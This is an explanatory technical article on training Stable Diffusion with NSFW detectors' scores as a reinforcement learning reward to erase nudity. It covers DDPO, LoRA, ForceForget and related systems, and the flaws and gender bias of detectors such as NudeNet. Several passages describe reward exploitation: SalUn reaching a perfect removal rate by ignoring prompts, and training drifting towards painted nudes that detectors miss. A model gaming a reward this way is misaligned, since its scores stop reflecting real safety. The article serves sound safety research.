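# Using an NSFW image classifier's scores as a training reward

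## How a nudity detector can train an image generator

A text-to-image generator turns a written prompt into a picture. Stable Diffusion, the open family of generators that most safety research uses, was trained on billions of captioned images from the web, some pornographic. It can therefore generate images of naked people, and it sometimes does so when the prompt doesn't mention nudity.

A nudity detector takes a picture and returns scores for how likely it is to show nudity or other NSFW ("not safe for work") content. Websites use these detectors for moderation, but the scores can also help train an image generator. The generator makes pictures, the detector scores them, and a training program adjusts the generator's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that later pictures score as safer. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and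 error using a reward, a number that rates each attempt. A reward based on a detector's scores is called a safety reward.

### From noise to image

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model: it produces a picture by removing noise in many small steps. To train such a model, engineers take a real image, add a known amount of random noise, and have a neural network predict that noise from the spoiled image. The error to reduce is the squared difference

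$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\|^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise that went in, $x_t$ the image at noise level $t$, $c$ the caption, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the prediction of a network with weights $\theta$.

Generation runs the other way, starting from pure noise, $x_T$. The network predicts the noise, the program removes part of it, and the slightly cleaner result goes back into the network. After $T$ steps, often 50, the result is the finished picture $x_0$. (Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, and a separate decoder turns the final result into pixels.) The prompt influences every step, because the network's cross-attention layers mix the encoded text into the image.

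Most versions of the procedure also add a little fresh randomness at each step. The next image is then a draw from a bell curve around the network's best estimate:

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}(\mu_\theta(x_t, c, t),\ \sigma_t^2 I).$$

So one prompt can lead to many different pictures, and a computer can calculate the exact probability of each step. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) built their method on this in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. They treated denoising as a series of decisions, one per step, with a single reward at the end.

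Fine-tuning means training a finished model further for a narrower purpose. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory, so most of the work on safety rewards uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so a layer that computed $W_0x$ now computes $W_0x + BAx$. Training changes only $B$ and $A$. If $W_0$ has 768 rows and 768 columns, it holds 589,824 numbers, while $B$ and $A$ with an inner dimension of 8 hold 12,288 together.

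The added part, $BA$, stays separable from the original weights, $W_0$. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, found that multiplying the added part by a factor below 1 moves the generator smoothly back towards its original behaviour, which makes it easy to adjust the strength of the training. But if a safety LoRA is released as a separate file, a user can avoid it by not loading it. A publisher who wants the change to stay has to merge $BA$ into $W_0$ before release.

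### One round of training

*ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) runs this loop with a pool of four one-word prompts: "nudity", "sexual", "naked" and "erotic". In each round, the program picks prompts from the pool at random, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates 32 images, each in 50 denoising steps. A pretrained NSFW classifier then scores every image, and the program subtracts twice the "porn" score from the "neutral" score to get a single number for each image.

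A picture that scores 0.9 for neutral and 0.05 for porn gets a safety reward of 0.9 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.8. One that scores 0.2 for neutral and 0.7 for porn gets 0.2 − 2 × 0.7 = −1.2. Han and Li rescale the safety reward and add an alignment reward, which measures how well the image matches a text description. Without the alignment reward, the generator could drift towards harmless pictures unrelated to the description.

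The training program adjusts the LoRA weights according to each image's advantage, which is how much better or worse it scored than comparable images. If the image scored better, the denoising steps that produced it become slightly more probable, and if it scored worse, they become less probable. The next round uses the updated generator, so the detector always scores images from the current version.

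The training doesn't need a correct picture to copy. It also doesn't depend on how the detector works, because Black and colleagues treat the reward as a black box that takes in an image and returns a number. Their own rewards didn't involve nudity. One was the image's file size after JPEG compression, which is a good test case because captions rarely mention file size, making it hard to control with a prompt.

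Training takes a modest amount of computation. Han and Li report 12 GPU-hours (hours of work on one graphics processor) for a nudity run of 60 training cycles, which they call epochs. Once training ends, the detector is no longer needed, and the generator runs as fast as it did before.

### Why train on a reward

An alternative is to keep explicit images out of the training data, as the developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) put that training run at 150,000 GPU-hours. They tested the model on I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from the older version 1.4, and still found them in 417 from version 2.0. Filtering may explain the drop, but this is hard to confirm because such a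 large training run is hard to repeat with one thing changed at a time. Users also complained that the filtered version produced worse images.

An output filter requires far fewer resources. Stable Diffusion's first release included one, which blocked explicit-looking pictures, but the code and weights were public, so anyone running the generator on their own machine could switch the filter off. Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) add in *SafeDiffusion-R1* that a filter leaves the generator unchanged. Anyone with the weights can also turn off methods that steer each picture away from nudity as it forms, because those methods don't change the weights.

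The remaining option is to change the generator's weights. Researchers call this concept erasure when the aim is to stop the generator from producing a chosen kind of content. Most erasure methods are supervised, so someone has to supply a target to train the generator towards. SafeGen, a 2024 method, uses sets of three images (nude, censored and harmless) to train the generator to produce a mosaic in place of sexual content. *ShieldDiff* (Han, Mohamed and Li, 2024) shows that this can also spoil the results of ordinary prompts. When asked for a "beautiful woman", the SafeGen model returned a picture that was entirely masked.

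Supervised erasure doesn't always need example images, though. Gandikota and colleagues' method needs only the name of the concept. A frozen copy of the generator provides the training target by predicting the noise with the word and without it. Training then pushes a second copy's prediction in the opposite direction from the change the word makes. The method depends on finding a word or phrase that covers what the developer wants to remove, which is harder for "unsafe" than for "Van Gogh".

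Training with a reward requires only a program that can score pictures. Nobody has to decide what should replace a naked body or describe in words everything that counts as unsafe. Han and colleagues give this as their reason for choosing reinforcement learning. However, the detector's scores become the working definition of "safe", so if the detector misses some kind of explicit image, the safety reward does nothing to discourage it.

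The other defences are still useful. Clark and colleagues expect developers to combine prompt filters, a safer generator and output filters. An output filter is hard for users to remove when a company keeps the weights on its own servers, so the argument for changing the weights is strongest for generators that anyone can download.

### How researchers measure the result

The common test is I2P, a fixed list of prompts in seven categories, including hate, harassment, self-harm and sexual content. Many of the prompts contain no explicit words, so I2P is a fair check on a generator trained on four explicit prompts. It cannot show how the generator responds to prompts written to defeat its training, so researchers use separate sets of attack prompts for that.

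The usual score on I2P is the nudity removal rate (NRR), which relies on NudeNet, an open-source detector that finds and labels body parts. Han and Li count an image as unsafe if NudeNet finds at least one of five exposed parts: buttocks, female breasts, female genitals, male genitals or anus. NRR is the share of images in which it finds none. The name is misleading because NRR doesn't compare the generator with its version before training. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has had no safety training, has an NRR of 78.3% on the sexual prompts in I2P, so training can add at most 21.7 points.

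NRR also doesn't measure what a picture shows in place of nudity. In Han and colleagues' tests, an erasure method called SalUn reached 100% on those prompts largely by drawing a random clothed person, whatever the prompt was.

CLIP score can detect this. It uses a model trained on pairs of images and texts to measure how well a picture matches a text. SalUn's pictures scored 19.07 against their prompts, while the unmodified generator's scored 27.28. But on a prompt for nudity, a picture with a low score may have lost only the nudity, or it may have lost everything. Some earlier papers treated a lower score on such prompts as a sign of success. Han and colleagues object, comparing two pictures made from the same pornographic prompt. SafeGen's picture, with most of its content destroyed, scored 23.98, while the picture from their own generator scored 32.34 and also contained no nudity. On harmless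 prompts a higher score is better, so researchers also compute the score on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures image quality across a whole set as the distance between the statistics of generated images and those of real ones. Lower is better, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores about 19.6 on COCO captions before any safety training. Because FID is computed over the whole set, it doesn't measure whether each image matches its prompt. Shuffling the images among the prompts would not change the score.

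### From DRaFT to the systems of 2026

In 2023, Clark and colleagues at Google DeepMind fine-tuned a generator with feedback from a pretrained NSFW classifier, an early trial of the idea that they describe in one paragraph of an appendix. They tried the prompt "swimsuit". Before training, most of the pictures showed people wearing swimsuits. Afterwards, they showed swimsuits laid flat. They report no numbers, so the experiment shows little more than that such a signal can change a generator's output. Their method, DRaFT, also differs from the loop above. It traces the score back through the classifier and into the generator's weights, so it needs access to the classifier's internals.

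ShieldDiff followed in 2024 with a full study using reinforcement learning. Its reward combined NudeNet's scores, weighted by body part, with a CLIP score to keep the pictures faithful to their prompts.

Four more systems appeared in 2026. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues, 2026) presented the first, CGRU, in January. CGRU trains Stable Diffusion 1.5 through LoRA, and the reward is one minus a public detector's estimated probability that the image is NSFW. Its main addition is a critic, a second network that estimates from a half-finished image what reward the finished one will get.

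SafeDiffusion-R1, from May, uses the same training loop without a nudity detector. Kumar and colleagues encode a handful of safe and unsafe descriptions with a CLIP-style model and compute the direction from the unsafe encodings to the safe ones. When a prompt looks unsafe, they shift its encoding in that direction and reward images that match the shifted encoding. The system's results are therefore evidence about the training loop, but not about using a classifier's scores as the reward.

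ForceForget came out in June. Dong Han and Yong Li call it "the first attempt to eliminate sexually explicit content creation" through reinforcement learning with their erasing reward and a safety adapter, an extra layer that acts on part of the encoded prompt. That may be true of this specific combination, but the general idea is older. ShieldDiff, which Han and Li wrote with a third author, had already used reinforcement learning to train a generator to stop producing nudity. DRaFT had used an NSFW classifier for the same purpose a year before ShieldDiff, and ForceForget cites neither paper.

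The latest of the four, from October, is *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* by Han and Lee (2026), not the Han cited earlier. It leaves the generator's weights frozen and uses detector scores to train a small separate network. Every few denoising steps, this network sets how strongly to push the picture away from unsafe content. It can therefore correct a picture that turns explicit halfway through, and developers can attach it to a generator without retraining the generator. But a user who has the generator can run it without the extra network, which is what others hoped to prevent by changing the weights.

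## The detectors and what their scores mean

All of these systems except SafeDiffusion-R1 take their reward from a third-party detector built for moderation or filtering. ShieldDiff uses NudeNet. ForceForget and CGRU each use a classifier that scores the whole image, and Han and Lee combine NudeNet with OpenAI's moderation service.

These detectors score the image and ignore the prompt, which makes sense because often only one of the two is unsafe. In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite harmless captions around harmful ideas, generated an image from each new caption, and labelled the text and image separately. In 8.4% of the pairs the image was unsafe but the text was harmless, and in 30.5% the text was unsafe but the image was harmless. A caption about fraud, for example, can produce an ordinary office scene.

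### Probabilities, confidences and verdicts

An image classifier gives the whole picture a score for each class on a fixed list. In most designs the scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, like probabilities, so if "porn" gets 0.7, the other classes share the remaining 0.3. NudeNet's body-part detector instead draws a box around each body part it finds and gives the box a label and a confidence score. These scores don't have to add up to 1, so one picture can have three boxes at 0.9 and another can have no boxes.

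A yes/no verdict comes from comparing a score with a threshold. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, write this as

$$y(I) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C(I) > th \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $C(I)$ is the classifier's score for image $I$, $th$ is the threshold, and 1 means NSFW. The verdict throws away the rest of the score. With a threshold of 0.7, a filter blocks a picture at 0.71 just as it blocks one at 0.99, and it passes 0.02 and 0.69 alike.

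A filter works well if its scores fall on the right side of a threshold, but a reward also depends on differences between scores far from that threshold. Suppose two pictures of fully clothed people score 0.02 and 0.10 for NSFW. The filter passes both, but training favours the first over the second, whatever caused the gap.

A classifier's score is calibrated if, among all the images that get 0.8, for example, about 80% really are NSFW. That helps a moderator choose a threshold, but a calibrated score still measures how sure the classifier is that an image is NSFW, and a reward should measure how explicit the image is. A well-lit photo of bare buttocks might score 0.99 and a dark, blurry sex scene 0.6. A reward of one minus the score would then be higher for the sex scene. Calibration is also an average over some set of test images, so a score can be calibrated overall but too high for one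 kind of picture and too low for another. Errors like these, which vary with what is in the picture, are the harmful ones. If a detector scored everything a little too high, the order of the pictures would stay the same and training would hardly change.

### NudeNet and its body parts

The name NudeNet refers to both a classifier, which sorts pictures into safe and unsafe, and a detector, which labels body parts as exposed or covered. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) used both, with a threshold of 0.7 for the classifier and 0.5 for the detector. The classifier flagged 73.58% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, while the detector found an exposed part in 33.36%. Some of that gap is intended, since the classifier is also supposed to catch pictures that are suggestive without being explicit. Because the two models can give such different results, it is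 incomplete to report only that NudeNet flagged a picture.

According to Kim and colleagues, NudeNet's training images came from the web and included illustrations such as anime as well as photographs. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of image safety classifiers, lists the same training data as "real-world". The two descriptions are compatible if "real-world" only means that the images were not AI-generated, which is the contrast Qu and colleagues draw. Either way, NudeNet's developers did not train it on AI-generated images, which it has to score when used as a training reward.

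NudeNet has no label for violence, or for a sex act under a blanket. Researchers also choose which of its labels count. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) follows the separate conventions of several benchmarks. For one set of attack prompts, it uses NudeNet version 2 and counts four exposed parts: anus, female breasts, female genitals, and male genitals. For three other sets, it uses version 3.4, counts detections scoring above 0.45, and adds buttocks and male breasts. Its tests on a newer generator, FLUX.1, use a threshold of 0.6. A picture of a shirtless man therefore counts as nudity in some of these tests and not in others. Each of the paper's tables uses the same settings for every method, so those comparisons are fair, but readers can't directly compare removal rates from different papers.

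NudeNet also makes obvious mistakes. Kim and colleagues report many false positives, including balls and fruit labeled as exposed female breasts. They could not check every image by hand, so they chose not to draw conclusions from small differences between methods.

Heng and Soh (2023) checked some of NudeNet's detections by hand in *Selective Amnesia*. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to forget nudity, generated images from the I2P prompts, and ran NudeNet on them with a threshold of 0.6. Of the 16 images NudeNet flagged for exposed female genitals, only 10 showed any. It also counted 83 exposed female breasts and no male ones, but many of the "female" breasts belonged to men. A reward that penalises body parts by label, as ShieldDiff's does, can therefore apply the wrong penalty even when NudeNet has correctly found bare skin.

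Sixteen images is a tiny sample, but there is a general reason to expect a poor hit rate. As a generator produces less nudity, correct flags become rarer while the false alarms mostly remain, so false alarms make up a growing share of the flags. *Scissorhands* (2024) fits this pattern. After erasure, NudeNet found no exposed sensitive parts in pictures from four explicit prompts but still flagged pictures from I2P, where the paper reports a significant rate of false positives. Some of those flags may have been correct, because I2P prompts often refer to nudity indirectly, for example by naming an artist known for nudes, and Heng and Soh found that their own generator still responded to such prompts.

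### Classifiers that score the whole picture

The "neutral" and "porn" scores in ForceForget's reward come from an open classifier that Chhabra released in 2020. Open NSFW classifiers commonly use five classes: drawings, hentai (explicit anime), neutral, porn and sexy.

Users of this scheme have used the five scores to define NSFW in quite different ways. *Large image datasets* (Birhane and Prabhu, 2020) defines the NSFW score as the sum of hentai, porn and sexy. By this measure, the bikini pictures in ImageNet, a large collection for training image classifiers, averaged 0.859. Leu and colleagues tested a classifier with the same five classes but counted a picture as NSFW only if its porn score alone exceeded 0.7. They would therefore count a bikini photo with most of its score under "sexy" as safe, although it is NSFW under the first definition.

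Han and Li's reward, the neutral score minus twice the porn score, is a third definition. If Chhabra's classifier has the usual five classes, this reward penalises explicit cartoons much less than explicit photographs, because the formula leaves out the hentai score. An explicit photograph that scores 0.90 for porn and 0.03 for neutral gets a safety reward of 0.03 − 1.80 = −1.77. An equally explicit cartoon, correctly classified as hentai, might score 0.90 for hentai, 0.05 for porn and 0.03 for neutral, and its reward would be 0.03 − 0.10 = −0.07.

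CGRU avoids this gap because its detector, from Falconsai, returns a single probability that the picture is NSFW. Falconsai made the detector by fine-tuning a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, for this one distinction. But that single score has to cover every kind of image. Vysotskyi and colleagues made their training prompts by captioning images from a dataset with the same five categories, so the prompts range from harmless scenes through suggestive photos to explicit drawings. Whether the reward treats a suggestive photo as better or worse than an explicit drawing depends on the order the detector learned, which nobody set for training a generator.

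Han and Lee wanted to cover more than nudity, so they average two detectors:

$$s = w\,n + (1 - w)\,m.$$

Here $n$ is NudeNet's score, $m$ is the score from OpenAI's moderation API, and $w$, between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight. The API is a hosted service, so researchers can send it images but cannot inspect the model behind it.

Averaging the two detectors' scores is more lenient than flagging a picture when either score is high. With equal weights, a gory picture without nudity that scores 0 on NudeNet and 0.9 on the API averages 0.45. Han and Lee set the threshold for unsafe at 0.5, so that picture would count as safe despite its high score on the API, the only one of the two that can detect gore.

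Scoring every half-finished image with both detectors would be slow, so they train a small network, called a probe, to imitate the blended score directly from the generator's compressed image. Part of the probe's training error measures how far its output is from the blended score, and part measures whether it falls on the same side of 0.5. This second part pulls the output towards 0 for a picture with a blended score of 0.45 and towards 1 for a picture at 0.55, so two nearly identical pictures on either side of 0.5 can get clearly different scores. The probe's scores guide training on half-finished images, and the original two detectors still score the finished image.

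Researchers mostly use Q16 in tests. It encodes a picture with CLIP and compares the result with two learned text encodings, one for morally positive content and one for morally negative content. Its training images came from SMID, a collection of photographs in which "morally negative" includes harm, inequality and degradation. Qu and colleagues concluded from that definition that Q16 covers violence, self-harm, hate and several other categories, but not sexual content. Researchers therefore often run it alongside NudeNet and call a picture unsafe if either one flags it. That combination reached an F1 score of 0.665 in Qu and colleagues' test. F1 combines the share of flagged pictures that are unsafe with the share of unsafe pictures that get flagged, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

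### How accurate they are on generated pictures

Qu and colleagues collected about 10,000 images, roughly half from the web and half from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures. Three of them labelled the images by hand. They then ran eight classifiers on the set, with these F1 scores for sexual content:

| Classifier | Real images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet (safe/unsafe classifier) | 0.650 | 0.596 |
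| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| Stable Diffusion's built-in filter | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |

Q16 is missing because it does not cover this category. The last three rows are general models that answer questions about images, and the rest are dedicated classifiers.

NudeNet came last on both real and generated images. This was its safe/unsafe version, so the result doesn't directly apply to the body-part detector that ShieldDiff uses and that most papers use for testing. NudeNet and NSFW_Detector, both trained on real images, did worse on generated ones, while MultiHeaded, trained only on generated images, did better on them. This suggests that developers should train a reward detector on generated images. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training data, because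 the web images and the Lexica images also differ in subject and style, and LLaVA did better on the generated set without this specialised training.

Qu and colleagues found two patterns in the generated sexual images that the classifiers missed: nudity in an artistic style, and grids of several small pictures. To test both, they took unsafe images that the classifiers had recognised correctly, used Stable Diffusion to repaint them as oil paintings at six strengths, and separately turned them into grids. After they removed versions whose content had changed, 17 originals and 153 variations were left. The classifiers generally made more mistakes as the paint effect got stronger or the grid got finer. The sample is small, but a generator can change style very easily.

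Whether a painted nude counts as an error depends on how "unsafe" is defined. Qu and colleagues judged images by content regardless of style, but they call it an open question whether unsafe content is still unsafe in artistic form. Their three labellers agreed only moderately, which limits how consistent a detector can be. Fleiss' kappa was 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

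NudeNet's score can also change completely while the picture looks the same. Qu and colleagues made tiny, carefully calculated changes to the pixels of pictures that NudeNet had classified correctly, and report that it then classified only 29.3% of them correctly. Calculating those changes required access to the classifier's internals, which reward training like ForceForget's does not have, so a generator is unlikely to arrive at the same changes.

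Newer and larger models still miss a good deal. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, from 2026, tests classifiers including GPT-4o and Gemini on 36,000 synthetic NSFW images. The classifiers missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual content, depending on the model. The paper focuses on context, such as one nude person in a crowd of dressed people. Because the images were designed to be difficult, the miss rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. They are more relevant when a classifier's score is used as a reward, because training can also move the generator towards images that the classifier handles badly.

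### Errors that depend on who is in the picture

Leu and colleagues ran three NSFW classifiers on about 22,700 ordinary photographs of people from two public datasets. All the photographs were safe, so every flag was a mistake.

The mistakes were mainly on pictures of women. The worst case was a CLIP-based classifier from LAION, the organisation behind Stable Diffusion's training dataset. On one dataset, it flagged 18.5% of the pictures of women and 0.7% of the pictures of men. Many of the women were playing sports, eating or posing for the camera. On the other dataset, the rates were 5.1% and 0.8%. The five-class classifier made far fewer mistakes, but on the first dataset it flagged women about six times as often as men (1.25% against 0.21%). Stable Diffusion's built-in filter came closest to equal treatment. It flagged 5.5% of the pictures of women and 4.1% of the pictures of men on the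 first dataset, with practically no difference on the second.

To find the cause, Leu and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture contributed most to its score. For LAION's classifier, these were usually faces, particularly women's. In one photograph, the map centred on a woman's face although a man with much more bare skin stood beside her. Stable Diffusion's filter instead had trouble with food, and flagged sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts.

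All three classifiers also flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin. Leu and colleagues advise caution about this result because lighter-skinned people appeared in about eight times as many images. The rate of wrong flags also varied with age. LAION's classifier wrongly flagged 12.3% of the pictures of people aged 15 to 29 and 3.5% of those aged 30 to 64. Stable Diffusion's filter had its highest rate, 9.1%, for children under 15, and many of those pictures showed babies in nappies or without clothes.

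The audit measures only false alarms. Leu and colleagues could not measure how much real nudity each classifier missed, because they had no reliable collection of NSFW images to test on and objected on ethical grounds to downloading one. A classifier that wrongly flags women more often may also be better at detecting nude women than nude men. That would still be a bias, and using the classifier's scores as a reward would pass it on to the model being trained.

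*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), a study of the reward models that developers use with image generators, describes the term "NSFW" as ambiguous and dependent on culture, and warns that NSFW classifiers may flag some identities or bodies more than others. A moderation team can adjust for this by changing the threshold or letting people appeal, but a training program uses the scores without such adjustments.

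### What training does with these errors

A filter that wrongly blocks a photo of a woman eating lunch affects one picture for one user, but using the same detector as a reward makes the generator slightly less likely to produce similar pictures. The detector isn't updated during training, so it repeats the error in later batches. Over many rounds, the generator could come to avoid close-ups of women's faces, or draw fewer women, without any single update looking wrong.

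The risk of rewarding features unrelated to nudity grows as training succeeds. Early on, some pictures in a batch are explicit and others aren't, so large differences in score mostly reflect nudity. Once nearly everyone in the pictures is dressed, the remaining differences increasingly reflect faces, food and style. A filter would pass all of these pictures, but training still ranks them by score and keeps adjusting the generator toward those ranked best.

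A detector that misses a painted nude lets one picture through when used as a filter, but when used as a reward it can make such pictures more common. If it scores a painted nude 0.1 for NSFW and a photographed one 0.9, for example, training would favour the painted version. An alignment reward can counteract some of this if it favours clothed people or photographic style, but the safety reward would still favour the painting.

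Leu and colleagues expect filters with these biases to reduce the number of women in datasets and generated images. They did not train a generator on the scores, so the size of the effect under a safety reward is unknown. A bias learned from the reward would be harder to undo than a filter's mistakes because it would be in the generator's weights.

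## From a score to a changed generator

A detector returns a single number for a finished picture. The denoising network in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has about 860 million weights, and even the small LoRA in SafeDiffusion-R1 has 2.4 million. To use the detector's number, a training program has to calculate whether to raise or lower each weight it can change.

Most of these systems build on DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), a policy gradient method from Black and colleagues. DDPO uses a sample of pictures to estimate how small changes to the weights would affect the average reward, then moves the weights in the direction that raises that reward.

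### Which way to move the weights

*Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) writes out how denoising fits the usual terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt $c$, the step number $t$ and the current noisy image $x_t$. The action is the slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ that comes next. The policy, meaning the rule for drawing an action in a given state, is the bell curve $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$. Every step earns a reward of zero except the last, which earns the score of the finished picture. Training tries to raise

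$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c),\ x_0 \sim p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)}\,[\,r(x_0, c)\,],$$

the average reward over the training prompts and the pictures that the generator makes from them.

If the detector is a black box, the program can't calculate how the score would respond to a small change in the picture. It can do without this, because the weights affect $J$ only by making some pictures more probable than others, and those probabilities are known at every step. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient of $J$ is also an average over generated pictures:

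$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\right].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ gives the direction to move the weights to make that step more probable. The reward only multiplies this term, so any detector that returns a number works, including one on another company's server.

For a bell curve, the log-probability of a step is

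$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma_t^2}\,\|x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t)\|^2 + \text{const}.$$

Making a step more probable therefore means moving the network's best estimate, $\mu_\theta$, towards the point where the step landed. Suppose the estimate for one number in the compressed image was 0.50 and random noise changed the value to 0.53. If the finished picture scored well, training moves the estimate for similar inputs towards 0.53, and if it scored badly, training moves the estimate away from 0.53. That shift of 0.03 may have had nothing to do with nudity. Over many pictures, the irrelevant shifts tend to cancel out and the relevant ones add up, which is why the method needs so many pictures.

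Training also needs randomness, because without it every step would land exactly on the estimate and there would be nothing to learn from. Kumar and colleagues train with a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, but people who use the finished generator can choose another. The researchers tested their generator with nine samplers, some of them deterministic, and the average nudity score fell to nearly zero with all of them.

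### A batch of four pictures

The raw reward is a poor multiplier. CGRU's reward, for example, is never negative, because it is one minus the probability that a picture is NSFW. The formula would therefore make every picture in the batch more probable, including the explicit ones, though it would give more weight to the safe ones.

The remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average reward. Vysotskyi and colleagues include a proof that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action. The probabilities of all possible next images add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so

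$$\int p_\theta\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta \, dx_{t-1} = \nabla_\theta \int p_\theta \, dx_{t-1} = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

and multiplying zero by a baseline still gives zero. Subtracting the baseline makes the estimate less noisy, though, so training needs fewer pictures.

Programs often divide by the standard deviation as well. This is called standardising, and it gives picture $i$ the advantage

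$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s + \delta},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Here is a made-up batch from one prompt, with ForceForget's safety reward (the neutral score minus twice the porn score) and no alignment reward:

| Picture | Neutral | Porn | Safety reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
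| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.8 | +1.47 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.1 | +0.37 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.65 | −1.1 | −0.86 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.70 | −1.2 | −0.98 |

The mean reward is −0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.82. All 50 denoising steps that led to picture A get the multiplier 1.47, and all 50 that led to picture D get −0.98. Picture B becomes more probable despite its negative reward, because its reward is above this batch's average. Later in training, when the average is higher, the same picture would get a negative multiplier.

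Now suppose training has worked and the next four pictures are all safe, with rewards of 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96. The gap between best and worst has shrunk from 2.0 to 0.06, but the advantages run from −1.34 to +1.34, a wider range than before. Standardising keeps the updates large even when the remaining differences in the detector's scores are trivial or wrong. A program that used the unscaled difference from the mean would make smaller updates as the rewards converged.

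Han and Li write their gradient with the raw reward, but their settings cap advantages at ±1.5, so the program must compute advantages. A cap stops one odd picture from dominating an update, but it can also weaken the correction of rare failures. If a program standardised rewards over a whole batch of 32, one explicit picture among 31 equally safe ones would have an advantage of about −5.6. The cap would cut this to −1.5, roughly a quarter of its original size.

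### Using a batch more than once

Each picture takes 50 denoising steps to generate, so it's wasteful to update the weights once and throw the batch away. But after one update, the pictures in the batch come from an outdated generator. The program corrects for this with the importance ratio,

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}},$$

where $p_{\text{new}}$ is a step's probability under the current weights and $p_{\text{old}}$ is its probability under the weights that made the picture. The gradient becomes

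$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\, A\right].$$

A step that has become 10% more probable counts 10% more. The correction works badly once the two generators differ a lot, because a few steps with huge ratios can then dominate the update. DDPO therefore borrows clipping from PPO (proximal policy optimization), a general reinforcement learning algorithm. In the version that Kumar and colleagues give, the program raises

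$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)\right],$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit.

Han and Li set $\varepsilon$ to 0.0003. A step from picture A, which has a positive advantage, stops contributing to the update once its ratio rises above 1.0003, and a step from picture D stops contributing once its ratio falls below 0.9997. If a step from picture D has become more probable, with a ratio of 1.0005 for example, the minimum selects the unclipped term and training continues to make the step less probable. SafeDiffusion-R1 and CGRU use an even narrower range of 0.0001. Vysotskyi and colleagues plotted CGRU's ratios before clipping and found them very close to 1, so reusing the pictures did little harm in that case.

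Clipping limits how far the generator can move in one batch, but not how far it can move over 60 or 300. Kumar and colleagues add a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to keep the generator from forgetting other abilities. They estimate it as $(\rho - 1) - \log \rho$ and report that it stayed below 0.05 throughout, which they take as a sign that the model didn't drift. But $\rho$, as they define it, compares the generator with the version that made the current batch. Small changes from round to round can still add up to a large change from the original generator, which this estimate would not measure.

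### ForceForget's run and its extra layer

ForceForget applies this procedure with few changes. Han and Li ran it for 60 epochs, at about 12 minutes per epoch, on two older graphics cards with 32 GB of memory each. If an epoch is one batch of 32 pictures, the detector scores only 1,920 pictures in the whole run, which is very few for DDPO. Clark and colleagues report that DDPO needed 50,000 scored pictures to reach 7.4 on a different task, where the reward came from a model that rates the beauty of pictures on a scale of 1 to 10.

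Han and Li found that DDPO with their combined reward erased nudity slowly and would have needed many more epochs to erase it thoroughly, so they added what they call a safe adapter. Stable Diffusion's text encoder turns every prompt into 77 vectors, one per token (a word or piece of a word), and fills the unused positions with padding. The cross-attention layers multiply these vectors by two weight matrices to get keys and values, which determine how the text influences the picture. In ForceForget, the last four vectors go through a separate trainable layer instead, and the other 73 go through the usual matrices with LoRA.

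A one-word prompt sits at the front, so the last four positions hold only padding. They still matter because the encoder lets each position draw on everything before it. Han and Li chose to adapt the end because changes at the front disrupt the prompt's meaning. In their tests, adapting the front tokens made the generator worse at following harmless prompts.

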